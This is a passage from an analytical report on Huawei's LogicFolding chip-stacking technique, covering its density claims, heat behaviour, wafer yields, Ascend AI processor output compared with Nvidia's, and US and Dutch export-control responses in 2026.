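The conversion also explains why Huawei's 2031 target is reported as two different numbers. techsoda gives it as 295 and He Tingbo as more than 400, but these are the same target on two measures, and each is about 2.6 times the density of today's flat chip. According to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”* (2026), Huawei's July roadmap has 292 for 2030 and over 400 for 2031. Ahmad and Wagner have 215 and 295 for the same years, which are Huawei's figures multiplied by the factor of 0.737.

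Huawei could reach its 2030 figure without smaller transistors by filling 94 per cent of two N+3 layers. If SMIC succeeds with the N+4 process that Ahmad and Wagner sketched, Huawei could also reach it while folding only about as much as it does now. Two full N+3 layers would fall short of the 2031 target, which Ahmad and Wagner think implies a third layer, much denser layers made with immersion machines, or EUV for part of the process. If Huawei is counting on EUV, the target depends on the machine that LogicFolding is supposed to replace.

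The same way of counting gives other companies even higher densities. AMD's MI450X has a top die made on TSMC's 2 nm process and a base die on an improved 3 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner calculate a theoretical density of 460.2 for the pair in 2026, which is 56 per cent above Huawei's 295 for 2031. Their figure is an upper limit because it treats both dies as dense logic, whereas AMD used the base dies in the earlier MI350X mainly for cache, input-output circuits and the on-chip network. Even so, two full layers on these TSMC processes would hold twice as many transistors as two full layers of N+3.

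That weakens the comparison with TSMC's own 1.4 nm process, due in 2028. If Huawei meets its target, it will match TSMC's planned density three years later, using at least two layers of silicon where TSMC uses one. By then, TSMC's customers could also stack 1.4 nm dies, which would make their chips denser than Huawei's again.

### Is LogicFolding new?

TechInsights, which dismissed LogicFolding in June as rebranded packaging, thought the two main unknowns were how Huawei would deal with heat and how far China's chip design software had advanced. It considered the software the bigger unknown and thought China's design software industry could become "a major disruptive force".

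According to 上海证券报's *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called LogicFolding a major breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which had been working in the field for almost ten years. Some Chinese commentators accepted that the engineering was real but not that Huawei had found a new law. They asked how LogicFolding differed from existing 3D packaging and whether outsiders had verified it.

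Huawei softened its claim for the "law" in July. In May, He Tingbo had presented the yearly improvement factors in her tau rule as coming from production experience. Her revised paper presents them as an expectation for the next decade, as ZeR0 (2026) points out in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*. She also added that the 13 per cent gain in clock speed was measured at room temperature with a 1.1 V supply.

The best argument for LogicFolding's novelty is that splitting a logic block, so that signals cross between layers in the middle of a calculation, is harder than stacking a self-contained cache as AMD does. Ahmad and Wagner accept this distinction and think LogicFolding can shorten critical paths as well as add cache or move input-output circuits out of the way. Huawei hopes the shorter paths will provide clock speed that SMIC's process cannot.

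techsoda also calls this a far greater engineering challenge, citing a report by O'Daily, but it overstates how close SMIC has come to its rivals. It writes that the Kirin 9030 Pro has a transistor density 10 per cent higher than Intel's Panther Lake. What Ahmad and Wagner found was a 10 per cent finer pitch in the lowest wiring layer.

The argument about difficulty also applies only to the extent that Huawei has split logic in the chips it sells. Heat was a reason for Huawei to be cautious about doing so.

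### Heat

Stacking makes cooling harder in two ways. It puts more transistors, and so potentially more power, into each square millimetre of the chip. Heat from the layer farther from the cooling surface also has to pass through the other layer to escape.

He Tingbo replied on 4 September with a third paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026). She argues that chips use most of their energy to move data, and that folding shortens the distance the data travels. She compares this to a working day in which "it is the travel that burns the majority of the energy".

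TrendForce reports that moving data takes more than 80 per cent of the energy in a module of a phone chip, while Tian Feng, a Chinese technology analyst whom 上海证券报 interviewed, gives the same percentage for a large AI cluster, as He Tingbo did in May. The argument does not depend on the exact number, because engineers have known for two decades that wires use much of a chip's energy.

The measurements compare Kirin 2026 with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro when both do the same amount of work. Most of the figures in the table come from 李's *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*.

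| Part of the chip | Power for the same work | Voltage | Power per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU (runs AI models) | −66% | 0.85 V to 0.55 V | −73% |
| GPU (graphics) | −58% | about 0.2 V lower | – |
| CPU performance core | −41% | 1.1 V to 0.9 V | −6% |
| DSP (processes signals such as sound) | −25% | – | +24% |

Shorter wires account directly for only a small part of these large savings. The CPU core did the same work at a 9 per cent lower clock speed, and switching power falls in proportion to clock speed. Together with the lower voltage, that should cut the core's power to 61 per cent of the old level, and Huawei measured 59 per cent. The shorter wires helped mainly by making the lower voltage possible. The core must also get more done in each cycle to do the same work at a lower clock speed, which suggests changes in its design or its memory.

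The NPU result depends even more on redesign. Tian says Huawei replaced one large and two small cores with four large ones. More cores can do the same work at a lower clock speed, which requires less voltage. The drop from 0.85 V to 0.55 V would by itself cut the energy per operation by 58 per cent. Shorter wires and other changes would then account for a saving of only about a fifth of the remaining energy. A flat chip could use the same method if it had room for the extra cores. Folding made that room, but the NPU also grew. Its power per square millimetre fell by more than its total power, so it must cover about 26 per cent more of the chip than before.

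A CPU core cannot use this method as effectively, because much of its work must be done in sequence. According to 李, He Tingbo expects improving this part to take another three to five years of design and software work.

The objection about heat proved right only for the DSP. That part used less power but shrank by 40 per cent, so it gave off more heat per square millimetre. Huawei says it has fixed this in Kirin 2027, whose DSP uses 47 per cent less power than the flat version and has a lower power density. Tian thinks companies rarely publish such counterexamples.

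Comparing chips at equal work also favours a folded chip the most. Heat is worst when a phone runs at full speed, a case that can be estimated from Huawei's other figures. At an unchanged 1.1 V, the fastest core's clock speed rises by 13 per cent while its area falls to 62.5 per cent. If each clock tick takes as much energy as before, power per square millimetre rises by 80 per cent. Even if shorter wires cut that energy by a fifth, the increase would be 44 per cent. Most phones run at full speed only in short bursts, so the chip may stay cool enough. But cooling may already have been a limit. Ahmad and Wagner found that the smaller cores of the flat Kirin 9030 Pro could not hold their rated clock speeds, which they attributed to heat, power or stability.

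He Tingbo does not claim that stacking by itself keeps a chip cool. She writes that the chip can use more power than before if designers use all the time they save to run a faster clock. 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026) reports that Kirin 2026's designers deliberately left high-power circuits unfolded, kept hot blocks apart and put the hottest ones where heat escapes most easily. Heat from the lower layer remains a problem, according to 财联社's *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026).

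The paper therefore shows that Huawei can keep a partly folded phone chip cool in ordinary use. That is enough for a product, but it does not show that Huawei can cool the more fully folded chips on its roadmap. Filling 94 per cent of two layers by 2030 would leave little room to keep hot circuits apart. Cooling is likely to be harder still in AI processors, which run at high power for hours and consist largely of the kind of circuit that Huawei avoided folding.

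### The first folded phones

Kirin 2026, sold as the Kirin 9050 Pro, first appeared in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone that costs between 19,999 and 24,999 yuan, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). TrendForce expects all folding phones to make up about 2 per cent of the world smartphone market in 2026. Huawei could therefore launch the chip without making as many as an ordinary flagship needs.

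At the launch, Huawei compared the phone with the Mate XTs, which uses the Kirin 9020:

- 42 per cent better performance for the device as a whole;
- 24 per cent more from a single processor core;
- 52 per cent more from all cores together;
- 142 per cent more in graphics rendering.

These gains include the move from N+2 to N+3 as well as folding, because the comparison is with the Kirin 9020, an N+2 chip from two generations earlier. In Ahmad and Wagner's earlier graphics tests, the flat Kirin 9030 Pro gained 70 to 79 per cent over the Kirin 9020. If Huawei's rendering figure is comparable with those tests, the folded chip improves on the 9030 Pro by about 35 to 42 per cent.

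The 24 per cent single-core gain appears to come entirely from a faster clock. Ahmad and Wagner list the Kirin 9020's fastest core at 2.5 GHz, and the new chip's 3.1 GHz is exactly 24 per cent higher. He Tingbo lists the older chip at 2.65 GHz, and by that figure the faster clock would account for 17 of the 24 percentage points.

In independent tests, the core of Apple's M1 from 2020 was 57 per cent faster than the flat chip's. If Huawei's new core does the same work per cycle at 3.1 GHz, that lead shrinks to 39 per cent, and the core of Apple's recent M5 is still about 2.4 times as fast. The gain from folding would equal about one year of progress at Huawei's own pace.

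On the day of the launch, Xiaomi, another Chinese company, announced a folding phone with a processor of its own design, the XRING O3, which is made on a 3 nm process and runs at up to 4.35 GHz. The 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC does not apply to Xiaomi, so Chinese phone buyers can already get a clock speed slightly above the 4.3 GHz that Huawei hopes to reach in 2030.

Before the launch, TrendForce expected the Mate 90 series, which opened for pre-orders on 31 August, to use the folded chip too. At least one version of the Mate 90 has the flat Kirin 9030 instead, so Huawei has not moved its whole flagship range to folded chips. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because phone makers often put an older chip in their cheaper models.

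### What is in the lower layer

Downing reported on 7 October that a teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro showed mostly cache and input-output circuits in the lower layer. This finding weakens the argument that Huawei has done something harder than stacking cache.

The finding does not contradict Huawei's transistor count. Ahmad and Wagner measured 25.5 mebibits of storage per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030's largest cache. At six transistors per bit, that is about 160 million transistors per mm², slightly more than Huawei's formula gives for logic. A second layer half filled with cache could therefore supply all the extra density Huawei claims without splitting any logic blocks. However, Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per mm² would then be a poor guide to how much logic the chip holds, which is what the formula and the comparison with a 1.4 nm process are supposed to measure.

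Cache in the lower layer would also fit Huawei's other results, in which folding sped up memory far more than it did the processor core. Cache usually gives off less heat than the cores, so it makes sense to put it beneath them. A core can also run faster with its cache directly below, because many of its slowest paths lead to memory.

Huawei can reasonably call this LogicFolding, since He Tingbo's definition covers memory and analogue circuits as well as digital logic. The word "mostly" also allows for some split logic, and she had said in May that Huawei folded only selected critical paths. But placing gates from one path on two layers, as she described, is what would distinguish Huawei's approach from AMD's, and the teardown suggests that only a small part of the first chip does this. The gains promised for later years depend on extending the technique to much more of the design.

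### The Qualcomm licence

LogicFolding seemed for a day to have won an important endorsement. On 5 October, Huawei (2026) announced that it had signed a broad, multi-year patent agreement with Qualcomm, in which each company licenses the other's patents. The same day, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported that the deal covered the patents behind LogicFolding and helped to validate Huawei's chipmaking. Bloomberg cited a Huawei spokesperson as saying that the agreement covered 5G devices, AI services, optical connections and networks.

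Qualcomm rejected the report in a statement that the analyst Max Weinbach obtained. A spokesperson said it was "not accurate" that the agreement related to LogicFolding and "incorrect" that Qualcomm was the net payer, according to IT之家's *高通澄清：与华为专利交叉授权协议“涉及逻辑折叠”并不准确* (2026). Qualcomm then published a similar statement on its website. Downing's article repeated Bloomberg's claim a day after the denial.

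The denial is the better evidence of what Qualcomm wanted from the deal, since it comes from the company said to have bought the licence. But it doesn't settle what the contract covers, because the terms are confidential and a broad licence could include patents on chip stacking even if neither side had them in mind. Qualcomm also agreed to buy some of Huawei's US patents outside mobile communications, in fields such as computing, AI and networking. 王 (2026), in *高通与华为达成专利许可协议后回应传言*, reports that the deal still needs regulatory approval.

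Even if Bloomberg was right, the licence would be weak evidence that LogicFolding works. A patent licence mainly protects the buyer from being sued. It does not require the buyer to use the technique or to have tested it, and it does not normally include the manufacturing knowledge needed to make it practical. Large technology companies often license whole portfolios to each other to avoid lawsuits. 王 writes that Huawei and Qualcomm already had a licensing relationship in the 4G era, which was largely one-way at first and gradually moved towards cross-licensing. A Qualcomm processor with logic split between two layers would be much stronger evidence, because Qualcomm, unlike Huawei, can choose to have its chips made with EUV.

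## 2025 and 2026: how many AI chips Huawei can make

A phone has one main processor, so a better phone needs a better chip. But AI companies train large models on tens of thousands of processors, and a company with slower ones can make up much of the difference by using more of them. If the EUV ban is meant to limit China's AI, then total computing power, the measure Harithas uses, is a better test of whether the ban works than the quality of the best chip.

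The House Select Committee on China (2025) made this argument in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 12 December 2025. It called total computing power "the single most decisive factor" in advanced AI and questioned a decision to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, sell its H200 in China. According to press reports the committee cites, officials had relied partly on estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C processors in 2026. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had expected Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend processors in all of 2025.

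### 2025: silicon from Taiwan

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the figure of 200,000 at a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

Later estimates are about four times as high. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study published in September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared Huawei's supplies of silicon and memory and estimated 805,000 Ascends for 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. They called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates 800,000 for 2025, but it uses some of SemiAnalysis's data, so its estimate is not fully independent. One possible reason for the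 gap is that Kessler was estimating what Huawei could make with Chinese suppliers, while the higher figures include processors it assembled from foreign parts.

Much of the silicon came from TSMC, despite the 2020 rule against making chips for Huawei. That rule depends on the factory knowing who the customer is, and Huawei concealed its role by having another company, Sophgo, place the orders. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, or about $170 per die.

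That supply was large enough to cover two years of production. The older Ascend 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two. Huawei made 805,000 processors in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, so it needed about 1.5 million dies that year. In 2024 it made mostly 910Bs and needed 0.5 to 0.8 million dies. If a fifth of the processors failed during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, the total for both years rises to between 2.5 and 2.8 million, which is still less than TSMC had supplied.

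SMIC did make some of the dies. In October 2024, SemiAnalysis thought TSMC's contribution was small compared with SMIC's (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*). It abandoned that view a year later, writing that Huawei would have made far fewer Ascends without TSMC's dies. There is also physical evidence of TSMC's role. In October 2025, TechInsights found that the 910C's main components came from TSMC and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the House Select Committee on China.

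Huawei's output in 2025 therefore mostly reflects how well the company evaded a rule other than the EUV ban, and it gives little indication of what China can produce under that ban.

### Memory as the limit

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the computing dies. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia buys its HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance from 31 December.

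Chinese buyers stocked up before the deadline, as they had with lithography machines. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that month alone, and that China's stockpile reached 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them.

They also concluded that logic chips would no longer be the constraint by the end of 2025. They expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by then, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Their estimate that 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions" of Ascend dies is too high, since that many wafers can hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even without defects. But even a fraction of that would exceed the supply of memory. In trade talks with Washington, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM and did not ask for lithography machines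 or access to TSMC, which suggests that Chinese officials also saw memory as the more urgent shortage.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce HBM. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They predicted that Huawei's total output would fall unless Huawei obtained more foreign memory.

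### 2026: about 1.5 million processors

Output rose instead, as Huawei had planned. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. A year later, Epoch AI added up Huawei's separate sources of memory and estimated 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number.

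The forecast of a decline was wrong mainly because Huawei designed a processor that doesn't use HBM. The Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower kind of memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for "prefill", the stage in which an AI model reads a user's input, because this requires a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has the same computing dies but uses HBM, which makes it suitable for training models and generating answers.

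Epoch AI compares processors by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia processor from 2022, and a processor that does half as many operations a second counts as half an H100. Each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. In the table, the computing power of the 910Cs is the institute's total minus that of the 950s.

| Processor | Source of memory | Processors in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
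|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

An old 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100, more than a new 950. The 950's two dies are about 400 mm² each, down from 665 mm² in the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of SMIC's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, 18 per cent of the 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400 mm² dies. These yields are hypothetical, but they show why Huawei would accept a slower processor once it had to rely on SMIC.

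The number of Ascend chips nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, but their combined computing power rose by only about half, if each 910B is counted as half a 910C. More than 40 per cent of the 2026 total depends on foreign memory.

The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. If none of the 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM were made in 2026, the total would fall by about 14 per cent.

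Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figure is the weakest. It starts from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Asian distributors and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. That matches the "several hundred dollars" that a Shenzhen broker remembered paying a year earlier. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that put the price at about $4,000 a stack by November 2026. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the whole processor.

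The Information also described how smugglers get the memory into China. US rules restrict finished processors based on their computing power, not the memory attached to them. Packaging firms outside China therefore attach HBM to deliberately weak processors, and workshops in China later melt the solder and remove the memory, cracking or warping many of the stacks. The Information relied largely on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules. But Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use memory from these two companies, and has asked some to find their own memory.

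SMIC's slow production also limits how quickly Huawei can respond to demand. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to packaging, compared with about three months at TSMC. Wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 would not become finished processors until 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

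### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million processors in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The gap in computing power is much larger. Nvidia's processors amount to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. At the end of the institute's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6 per cent. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25-fold.

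The EUV ban accounts for only part of that difference. An average Nvidia processor does 6.6 times as much computing as an average Ascend. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its newest generation, fits about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's N+3, and EUV is a large part of the reason. The rest of the 6.6-fold difference comes from larger dies, better designs and higher power. The fourfold gap in the number of processors comes mainly from memory, which the United States restricts under separate rules.

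H100-equivalents also don't account for software quality or memory bandwidth. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its processors probably reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate answers, than in computing speed. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but less than a sixth of its peak computing speed.

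Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make if it used only Chinese HBM and none of the slower memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory makers would close much of the gap in supply by 2028, but Nvidia's processors would improve so fast that Huawei's total would be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei in 2028 would raise that figure to about 11 per cent. The institute considers that amount implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte.

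These forecasts depend on how quickly CXMT expands, and a design change can make a forecast based on memory supply wrong, as happened with SemiAnalysis's prediction for 2026. However, Huawei's output in 2028 would have to be ten times the estimate to reach even a tenth of Nvidia's.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, and optical links between the racks let all the processors exchange data at full speed. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, connects 72 processors in one rack with copper cables, and each processor can send data more than twice as fast as a 910C. The House Select Committee on China accepts that the CloudMatrix outperforms the NVL72 as a whole system, but notes that it needs more than five times as many processors to do so.

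A CloudMatrix probably uses several times as much electricity as an NVL72. It has 5.3 times as many processors, so it would use no more power only if each Ascend and its share of the network drew less than a fifth as much as their Nvidia equivalents. That is unlikely, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts and optical links need extra power.

China can supply this power more easily than most countries. The committee's letter quotes SemiAnalysis's view that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints". *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes multi-gigawatt substations, built for aluminium mills, that China could convert for data centres in less than six months. Parts are scarcer than power, and a single CloudMatrix uses 768 dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM.

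According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), Huawei said in September 2025 that it had delivered more than 300 Atlas 900 systems, the hardware CloudMatrix is based on. If each had 384 processors, that would be about 115,000 processors in total. The next version, the Atlas 950, can connect 8,192 processors, though they can no longer all communicate at full speed. If Huawei built it only with the 950DT, the estimated 2026 supply of that processor would fill just 39 systems of the maximum size.

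### The Ascend roadmap and folding

LogicFolding does not affect any of these figures yet. According to He Tingbo's May paper, it will reach AI processors only around 2030, with the Ascend 990. The speeds in the table come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and are in thousands of trillions of operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

| Processor | Year | Speed | Memory bandwidth | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
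| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 1 | 1.6 TB/s | No |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 4 TB/s | No |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 | 9.6 TB/s | No |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | 14.4 TB/s | No |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | – | – | No |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | – | – | Yes |

Peddie reports that in September 2026 Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two versions and brought the training version forward by nine months. Huawei's plan to quadruple speed by 2028 relies mostly on putting more silicon into each package, because SMIC's next process would raise density by only about 20 per cent. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, two years before Huawei's first folded Ascend and on a much denser TSMC process.

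When folding arrives, it will fit more transistors into each processor's footprint, which will provide more computing power per gigabyte of scarce memory, but each processor will need more silicon from SMIC.

### What folding does to a wafer's output

Huawei's density figures, 155 for a flat chip and 238 for a folded one with two layers, show how much more silicon folding needs. For the same number of transistors, the ratio is:

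2 × 155 ÷ 238 ≈ 1.30

That is 30 per cent more, slightly above the 25 per cent that follows from the area of Huawei's folded processor core.

Take a flat chip of 1.4 cm², about the size of the Kirin 9030, and assume 0.3 defects per square centimetre. A simple formula gives the share of chips that escape every defect:

yield = e^(−area × defects)

The share of flat chips that work is e^(−1.4 × 0.3), or 66 per cent. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², so it has room for 505 such chips if we ignore the waste at its edge, and 332 of them work.

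The folded chip uses 1.82 cm² of silicon, half on each layer. If the factory joins whole wafers, as Huawei does, both halves must be free of defects, so the yield is e^(−1.82 × 0.3), or 58 per cent. One wafer's worth of silicon makes 388 folded chips, of which 224 work, 32 per cent fewer than before. Even if every folded chip ran 13 per cent faster, as Huawei's phone core does, the wafer would provide 24 per cent less computing power.

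The loss grows with the size of the chip. The 4 cm² chip in the table is the size of one Ascend 950 die, and 8 cm² is close to the largest die a lithography machine can print. The last column shows what would happen if the factory could test each layer and join only the good ones. None of the figures include losses from the bonding itself.

| Area of flat chip | Good flat chips per wafer | Good folded chips, whole wafers joined | Good folded chips, layers tested first |
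|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 cm² | 332 | 224 | 295 |
| 4 cm² | 53 | 28 | 62 |
| 8 cm² | 8 | 3 | 14 |

Testing layers before stacking them would turn the loss into a gain for large chips, because each layer is a smaller piece of silicon and so less likely to have a defect. But the factory would have to attach the layers one by one, which usually means wider connections and a coarser split of the circuit. Sources disagree about whether China can buy the machines. Epoch AI lists them as free of export controls, while B.W. Yang, the Taiwanese professor, described them as strictly controlled.

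Redundancy would also help, because Huawei can sell AI processors with a few faulty units switched off. If this made half of all defects harmless, the loss for the 1.4 cm² chip would fall from 32 to 28 per cent. The loss could not fall below 23 per cent, because the folded chip would still need more silicon.

Using an older, cheaper process for the lower layer could make a bigger difference. He Tingbo writes that LogicFolding can join wafers from different processes. If the older process had almost no defects and the lower layer stayed the same size, each 7 nm-class wafer would have to supply only the upper layers, enough for 590 good chips instead of 332. This is a best case, because an older process fits fewer transistors into the same area. The approach would work best if the lower layer held mainly input-output circuits, which gain less from smaller transistors.

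Whether the loss matters also depends on how many processors Huawei has memory for. At the assumed defect rate, and with a fifth of processors failing in packaging, 1.5 million Ascends with two flat 4 cm² dies each would need about 5,900 wafers a month. Folded versions made from whole wafers would need about 11,000, which is still less than a fifth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. If China's memory makers could supply enough memory for ten times as many processors, the flat versions would need 59,000 wafers a month, which is within the 80,000 expected for 2027, but the folded ones would need 110,000. Folding would then limit how many processors Huawei could make, unless SMIC had expanded much further or reduced its defects.

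## May to December 2026: how officials, ASML and analysts responded

Investors reacted to LogicFolding on 25 May, the day of Huawei's keynote. Fortune reported that SMIC's shares rose more than 18 per cent and those of its rival Hua Hong rose by the daily limit of 20 per cent. By early December 2026, no US official appears to have commented publicly on LogicFolding, although several had spoken about ASML's machines and about AI processors in general.

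### Replies to the announcement

The direct replies came from analysts and engineers. Kitty Fok, who runs research at IDC China, told Bloomberg that tau scaling summarised existing industry trends and might give Chinese chipmakers "a new reference point" for getting past the limits of their processes. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in TechCentral.ie's *Huawei touts new chipmaking technology to sidestep US restrictions* (2026) that Huawei's trajectory "will likely heighten US concerns". In June, PhoneArena's *U.S. chip scientist says Huawei's plan to make advanced node chips* reported that an American scientist considered the plan "viable".

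None of them said that the EUV ban had failed. Fok and Chen spoke before anyone outside Huawei had examined a folded chip, and a viable method can still cost too much.

Fortune went further, writing that if Huawei mass-produced 1.4 nm chips, it would defy the industry's view that chips of 5 nm and below need EUV. But that view is about printing small transistors, and stacking two layers of larger ones doesn't contradict it.

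### Washington and The Hague

When Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in 2023, Republican committee chairs wrote to the Commerce Department within weeks. LogicFolding seems to have prompted no such letter. Congress was more worried about Chinese companies obtaining foreign chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, was asked about a gap in the rules for foreign chip factories in a letter of 17 July 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter quoted a report that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing". On 6 August the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Kessler that chipmakers still had to check their customers more carefully.

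In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced processors to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send such processors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It also makes it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to show a foreign factory that their orders are harmless.

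The rule is relevant to the EUV ban, although it doesn't mention folding. The best foreign processors are made in factories that have EUV machines, so a Chinese company that rents those processors in Malaysia benefits from EUV without owning a machine. Officials who thought Huawei could soon supply equally good processors would have less reason to block these rentals.

The Commerce Department's only known intervention on EUV itself came in June 2026, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives in several meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) recounts the story, which Bloomberg first reported. Unnamed senior officials added that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment, but they refused to show evidence because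 they considered it too sensitive.

ASML denied shipping an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. It said a machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could easily move or run one without the company noticing. ASML also compiled a list of its EUV machines, which shows 314 in operation worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

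The chips are also evidence against Lutnick's suspicion. The uneven lines that Ahmad and Wagner found in SMIC's finest wiring point to quadruple patterning, which an EUV machine would have made unnecessary. SMIC evidently did not use one for the finest wires of its best phone chip, though this doesn't rule out an EUV machine in a laboratory.

If Lutnick turned out to be right, the ban would be failing, because China would have an EUV machine. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, instead concluded from the episode that there is a limit to what Chinese chipmakers can do with old equipment and new methods, with EUV out of reach and immersion machines getting harder to buy.

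In answers to parliament that Reuters reported on 14 May, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, opposed an American bill that would force allies to stop selling immersion machines to China. *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives his main reason as the bill's "extraterritorial" reach. He also warned that the bill could harm the market position of Dutch companies. The Reuters report came eleven days before Huawei's keynote, so he was not responding to Huawei, and his objection did not change the Dutch restrictions on EUV.

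### What ASML says, and what it sells

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave the best-known warning about export controls on 20 May, five days before Huawei's announcement. He told Reuters that further restrictions would push China to develop competing machines faster, and compared the country to someone in a desert who is cut off from food and has to plant a garden. "It's a matter of survival," he said. Fouquet was talking about the plan to restrict older chipmaking machines, though people have since applied his remark to LogicFolding.

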